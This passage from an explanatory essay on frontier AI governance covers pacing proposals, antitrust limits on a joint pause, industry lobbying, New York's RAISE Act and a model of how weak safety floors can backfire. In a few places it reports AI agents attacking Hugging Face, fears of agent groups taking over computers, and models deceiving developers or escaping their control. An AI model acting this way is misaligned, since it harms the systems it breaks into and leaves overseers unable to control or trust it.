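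Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board must consult the trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy does not give the trust a veto.

Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81 billion. The money makes it easier to pay for idle time, but it came from investors who expect the company to grow. So far they have not objected to caution. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay, eleven days after trading began. Investors plainly did not regard the delay as a disaster, though the rise may have had other causes and they might react differently to a delay of six months.

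Staff at AI companies have more influence than staff in most industries because the best researchers are hard to replace. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Employees can also leave in protest. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in 2024 and said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Employees who resign this way warn the public, but they can no longer argue for caution inside the company.

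In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI's stated objection was to how the communication with METR was done, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

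Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Companies have secrets to protect, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But outside evaluators rely on employees to talk to them frankly, and even a justified dismissal may make the remaining staff more careful about what they say.

### Joint promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, guard them against theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

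Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Rivals and customers could therefore learn little about whether companies were keeping this promise. The scores don't show how well companies kept it, because a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero.

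The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, under President Trump. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

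1. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the controls and receive the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, deadlines or limit on speed. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, argues that every frontier developer already had all four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that each company can choose its own auditor and method of testing. The accord does make it easier to spot a signatory that breaks its word by having no outside auditor.

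### Enforcing a public promise

Consumer-protection law can sometimes hold a company to a promise that no law required it to make. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice, but not that the company meant to deceive them. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A first offence usually leads to an order without a fine. Facebook, for instance, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

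The FTC would have a fairly simple case against an AI company that told customers an outside auditor checks its safeguards when it had never hired one. It would have more trouble with a promise of "robust" controls, because people can disagree about what counts as robust. AI Central complains that the White House AI accord uses "should" throughout, but the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also includes a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is probably where an FTC lawyer would start.

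This law works best against a company that secretly breaks its promise. It does little to stop a company from openly withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did in February. A promise about a distant catastrophe may also have little influence on what customers buy, which would make deception harder to prove. Still, AI Central reports that on 30 September the FTC revealed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, covering what they disclosed about a series of incidents with AI agents and how they contained those incidents.

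### The calls for pacing

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. In 2026 calls to slow down began to come from inside the companies.

In June, Anthropic published an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In it, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about technology and society, told Scientific American that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

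In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks allowed people with quite different views of the danger to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

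Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of uncontrolled agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought an extra year or two would be useful.

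Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, so that others could trust the developer's claims about its own work. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China's.

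Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the slowdown within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the slowdown and argued instead that unsafe AI would not sell.

President Trump rejected the idea. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That left the companies to arrange any slowdown themselves, but Amodei had already acknowledged that they would need the government's help to do it legally.

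Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Unless evaluators have that access, a company has less reason to believe that its rivals have slowed down.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Some agreements are so likely to be harmful that courts treat them as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A promise by rival developers to stop building and releasing new models looks a lot like a limit on output.

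A good reason for the pause might not make it lawful, even under the rule of reason. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethical rules barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was bad for the public in their profession.

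Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI companies than to the engineers, because the harm the companies fear is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't their customers. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also thinks the law already protects such agreements as *ancillary restraints*, limits on competition that are a necessary part of a legitimate joint project.

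John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies have made their position worse by talking about slowing down. He told Clubic, in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, that they could instead have proposed joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested in safety research together but each set its own timetable. Such an arrangement would be legally safer because it leaves out the shared limit on speed that Amodei wants.

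Companies may avoid an agreement even if they expect to win in court. Felstead warns of years of litigation, and a company that lost would owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides. Some AI users have already sued, even without a formal agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They claim that the companies' public statements about pacing amount to an illegal agreement.

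### Three ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a pausing scheme that Felstead uses to compare the legal risks. Developers test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety standards. Developers could arrange the scheme in several ways.

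| | Who decides on a pause | What keeps companies to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Each company's contract with the auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | The companies, under rules they have all accepted | Notification, inspection and penalties | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |

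The more firmly a scheme binds the companies, the more it looks like a cartel. Notification, inspection and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but a plaintiff can also use them as evidence of an agreement and its terms.

Embedded evaluators might reduce this conflict. A company can let METR's evaluators work inside it without making a deal with its rivals. If METR then published whether each company had slowed down, the others could decide separately whether to follow. This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as it sees the other doing so. Competitors may lawfully reach the same decision independently. But if each announced in advance that it would slow down when the others did, plaintiffs could argue that the announcements were offers and the slowdown was acceptance.

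### Safety agreements and cartels

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse.

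They have reason to be suspicious. Suppose two developers share a market and each spends $10 billion a year on new models just to keep up with the other. If they agree to stop for a year, each keeps its customers and saves $10 billion, whether or not the pause makes anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this motive because it assumes development is free. An agreement on safety standards can have a similar effect. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a standard also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale.

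Companies can also use a joint standard to avoid improving safety. The European Commission fined several carmakers about a billion dollars in total because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a weak safety test and promising not to do more than it requires.

Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption and proposes narrower changes in his article on safety collaborations. Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for restrictions that are demonstrably linked to safety, public, temporary and open to review. Congress could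 also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. This would help developers warn each other about dangerous models, but it would not protect a joint pause.

Regulators could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Neither step would stop a private lawsuit, so the companies would still run some risk.

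A law that required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pause. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In his November essay, Amodei similarly proposed that the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

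## How do companies influence the rules that bind them?

Frontier developers would help shape any law that slowed them down. Companies lobby officials, fund election campaigns, draft bills, supply expertise, hire former officials and sometimes threaten to leave. Most of this is legal and some of it is useful. Such influence is regulatory capture only if the resulting rules serve the industry at the public's expense.

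The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because they have more at stake in it than anyone else. Suppose a weak testing rule saves five developers $100 million each and costs 100 million people the equivalent of $10 each in extra risk. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but each developer has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone writes to a legislator about $10. Even an honest legislator might vote for the weak rule after hearing only the companies' side. The theory works best for rules that voters don't notice, so it may apply less well to AI, which American voters noticed in 2026.

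### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they spend. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods.

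AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown fast. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending almost doubled to $2.22 million, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026).

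These sums are still small for such large companies. Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue in the third quarter. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021.

Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. OpenAI listed safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic listed export controls and a bill to make data centre developers pay their own electricity costs. The spending figures don't show whether a company lobbied for a strict rule, against it, or for an exception that only it needs.

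### Campaign money

The larger sums went into elections, mostly through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Two rival networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found in federal election filings that half of Public First's donations came from Anthropic. The table combines those filings with the election results in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

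| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Meta put another $65 million into its own committees, which favoured lighter rules, then took back $25 million before the election.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The contest over Alex Bores is better evidence. Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He lost in June, even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him.

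The victory also brought setbacks. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Safety advocates became more active, and in November Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

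Democrats did well across the country, so AI was not the only reason for these results. Still, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and candidates had less to gain from the industry's support. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar.

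A donation does not guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that its donors opposed. But opponents of regulation need less from politicians than its supporters do. A federal safety bill has to pass the House, usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and must then avoid or override a presidential veto. An industry that keeps 41 senators on its side can therefore block the bill even if many of the candidates it backs lose.

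### Expertise, jobs and the threat to leave

Legislators would need AI companies' help even without campaign donations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that governments often know too little about AI to ask the right questions. Companies know what their models can do and which tests work, so rules written without their input might fail or cause harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence, replies that the government should collect information from companies but not let them write the rules.

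A legislator can ask a developer how long a safety test takes without letting it choose the legal minimum, but the developer's answer may mix fact with preference. If a developer says that six weeks of testing is impractical, an official without technical staff cannot tell whether the test is impossible to finish or just expensive. Asking a rival developer or an outside evaluator would help, as would hiring people who have run such tests.

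Expertise does not fully protect a regulator from capture. The Atomic Energy Commission had its own laboratories and still approved the Lake Erie reactor despite its experts' doubts, because it also wanted the industry to grow. Governments also don't have time to learn everything before they act. In September 2026, the sponsors of the New York, California and Illinois safety laws asked developers to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

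Governments gain knowledge when they hire people from the industry, but this can create a conflict of interest. An official who hopes for a company job later has a reason not to offend the company now. Former officials who work for the industry also know whom to call and which arguments work. Josh Vlasto, one of the two operatives who run Leading the Future, was once a Democratic aide. But a career in technology does not always produce an official who favours the industry. Bores worked for the software company Palantir and several start-ups before he wrote the RAISE Act. A long ban on moving between government and industry would reduce the conflict, but it would also discourage the few qualified people from joining the government.

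Companies can also warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to go. Advertisements against New York's bill claimed that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

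The threat to leave a state is weaker against a safety law than against a tax on local offices. The RAISE Act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a developer that moved its engineers to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its New York customers. The stronger version of the threat is that Chinese companies may overtake American ones if the American companies slow down.

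### How New York's bill changed

Wiener had already tried to pass a stricter California law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after the industry campaigned hard against it. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, focused on transparency. According to San Francisco Public Press, legislators cut its fines and removed outside audits after lobbyists complained. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic, which spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, was the only major AI company to endorse it publicly.

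Bores and his co-sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted New York to go further. Before introducing the RAISE Act, Bores sent drafts to the leading AI companies, and some sent back detailed comments. He told Transformer that California venture capital groups had declined to send comments and later spent money to defeat the bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025, after an amendment removed a requirement for outside audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the process.

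New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and can demand changes as a condition of signing. This gave the industry six months to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked her to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen and Horowitz's firm supports, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. Leading the Future began attacking Bores on television and online.

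The bill's supporters wrote 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about it. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election campaign, and Ron Conway, a donor to Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco.

In December Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with California's, with minimal changes. A source quoted in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* described her message to the sponsors as "Take it or leave it." The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back in, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026.

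The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed, with the amended text published by the Senate. The first version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 | Who wanted the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Hochul |
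| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | Hochul |
| Reporting the theft of a model | Required if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | Required if the theft caused death or injury | Hochul |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | The sponsors; Hochul had proposed 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul, who had proposed a $1 million limit |
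| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security officials | A new state office as well as the attorney general | The sponsors |

The change to theft reporting may matter more than the change to the fines. The first version would have required a developer to warn the state within three days of discovering that someone had stolen its most dangerous model. The final version requires a report only if the theft leads to someone getting hurt. A developer must still report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hochul's rewrite also dropped a clause on models trained from the outputs of larger ones. The sponsors had meant that clause to cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so dropping it left a gap for Chinese companies, even though the industry had warned about losing to China.

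Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her spokesperson said campaign donations had no effect on her decisions. There were respectable arguments for copying California. Companies would have one set of rules to follow in two large states, and President Trump was preparing an order against differing state laws. According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul went further than Tech:NYC, New York's technology lobby, had asked.

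One of those sources guessed that the super PAC had frightened her. That may be true, but governors and legislators negotiate such amendments in private, and no public record links any specific cut to a specific company. The sponsors did keep some of what they wanted. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Gounardes said that New York now had the strongest law in the country.

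Other states followed a similar pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. This is consistent with regulatory capture, but legislators may also prefer requirements that some company has already shown it can meet. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 New York's governor vetoed a bill requiring AI services to warn users about mistakes. The bill had passed almost unanimously, but trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. That month, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a new proposal that would bring back independent audits.

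### The fight over preemption

The industry's biggest goal in Washington has been *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. A company that sells in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. But Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so preemption on its own would remove state rules without replacing them.

The Trump administration tried and failed to get preemption of state AI laws into two bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Democrats and some Republicans opposed it. The administration has had more success in court. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day. A court blocked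 the law three days later, and legislators began replacing it with a narrower one.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in a draft House bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and require large frontier developers to plan for risks and report serious incidents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Federal requirements that could make people safer if added to state laws could therefore make them less safe by replacing those laws.

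OpenAI took a softer position that month, calling for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would build on state laws, including a fairly strong one in Illinois. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that OpenAI's proposal gave much more detail on preempting state laws than on how to measure the risks or who would assess them. If Congress had enacted it in that form, the states would have lost their powers before the federal system was ready.

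Neither proposal became law before the November election, in which Democrats won control of the House. Semafor had reported in June that many Democrats wanted to wait until after the election, when they might have more say over the final bill.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic made its own offer in the autumn. On 16 October Politico revealed that the company had been showing a draft federal bill to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Blocking a model would work as follows:

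1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department but possibly paid by the developer, assesses the company and its models.
2. An evaluator that finds such a risk reports it to the department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The judge decides. No other federal agency may order a suspension.

The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains.

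Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the bill would protect Americans less against catastrophe than existing law does. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his objection that the department would have to show that no measure milder than suspending a model would prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. States would lose their own power to suspend a model. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. Bullock was surprised that evaluators would not need a government licence, since they might compete for customers by offering the least demanding audit.

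Bores pointed out that the bill fell short of Anthropic's own standard. In June, Anthropic (2026) had written that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules matched or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement Mowshowitz reproduced that the draft was meant for discussion and needed improvement. He said it left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law to the states, and that Anthropic planned to clarify their role in setting standards for evaluators. The damage threshold came from California law, but he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. He said Anthropic wanted a court involved because the power to halt a model could be abused, but that the burden of proof "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the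 draft would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and Mowshowitz agreed this was a big improvement.

Anthropic's fear of abuse was reasonable after the February dispute over military use and the forced withdrawal of its models in June. Mowshowitz answers that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also complains that the threshold would have excluded the July attack on Hugging Face. That complaint is partly unfair, because Cimino said the draft required developers to report models that break out and get into other systems. A judge could also suspend a model after a minor attack if it showed that a much larger one was imminent, though proving that in time would be difficult.

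### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said in September that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation (The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*). But the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation that benefits them. A single national rule saves companies money on lawyers, and some rules hurt competitors more than the company asking for them. An audit that costs $5 million a year is trivial for Anthropic but would take a quarter of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 million. Regulation can also reassure customers and voters, and executives may support it because they are afraid of what they are building.

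A company can have all of these motives at once, and any of them would lead it to speak in favour of "sensible rules" in much the same way. The motives are easier to tell apart when they lead to different choices. A company that mainly wants one national rule should lose interest in a federal bill that leaves state laws in force. A company that wants to burden small rivals should oppose exemptions for them. Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers by covering only those with over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual research spending. This counts against the theory that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with paperwork, but not against the theory that it wants to slow its larger competitors.

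It is harder to tell whether a company is motivated by concern for public trust or by fear of the risk. A company that mostly wants to look responsible should favour rules that require what it already does, as SB 53 largely did for the leading developers. A company that fears the risk should also accept rules that could seriously harm its business. Anthropic's funding of Public First is some evidence of sincerity, since the money helped elect people who want to regulate Anthropic. The weak blocking power in its October draft is evidence against sincerity, unless distrust of the Trump administration explains it.

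One option in Anthropic's June framework would let the government restrict a model immediately in an emergency, with the restriction lapsing after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would protect the public quickly and still limit abuse. If Anthropic lobbied for this option even without preemption, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for its lobbying. Amodei's November call for the government to block inadequately protected models was a step in this direction.

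Companies' private requests would be better evidence than their public statements, but California's legislature refused to release its correspondence with the industry about SB 53. The public learned what was in Anthropic's draft only because someone gave it to a reporter.

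## Can a safety rule leave AI less safe?

Companies that oppose a safety rule often say it would do more harm than good. They have an interest in saying so, but they can be right. A rule may let one company leave safety work to another, penalise risks that are worth taking, send customers to less careful developers, or keep new companies out of the market. The danger depends mostly on whom the rule covers and how strict it is.

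### How a weak floor can backfire

Many AI products are built by two companies. A developer trains a general model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into an assistant that helps doctors read scans. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard for the specialist can make the finished product less safe. A legislature might reasonably set such a standard because the specialist knows more about hospitals.

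In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The two companies first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then raises safety to some level, and the specialist can raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs it more than the last.

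Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, bringing the product to 0.50, because further improvement would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40, which is less than the 0.50 the two companies were already achieving. Before the rule, adding nothing would have reduced the developer's profit, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer's revenue would have halved. With the rule, if the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to provide the full 0.40. The developer's revenue falls only to 0.20 and its costs fall to zero, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The specialist keeps just 0.04, but that is better than dropping the product, so it accepts and safety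 falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 on the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
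| 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.30 changes nothing, because the developer would earn only 0.15 by relying on it. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 make the product less safe. A floor above 0.50 can't reduce safety, because it requires more than the companies provided without one. But the developer still leaves most of the work to the specialist. With a floor of 0.60, the developer adds only about 0.05, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up. If the floor is above 2.00, the companies together can't cover their costs, and nobody makes the product.

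Putting floors on both companies gives the best result in the table. Each earns more than it did without a rule, but a simple promise would not have been enough, because once the developer had added its 0.50, the specialist would make more money by adding only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may ask for regulation partly because it makes their partners do their share.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire however the companies split the revenue, unless one company takes all of it. The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the developer's share is smaller. If the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire.

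#### Why Tsoy finds no such effect

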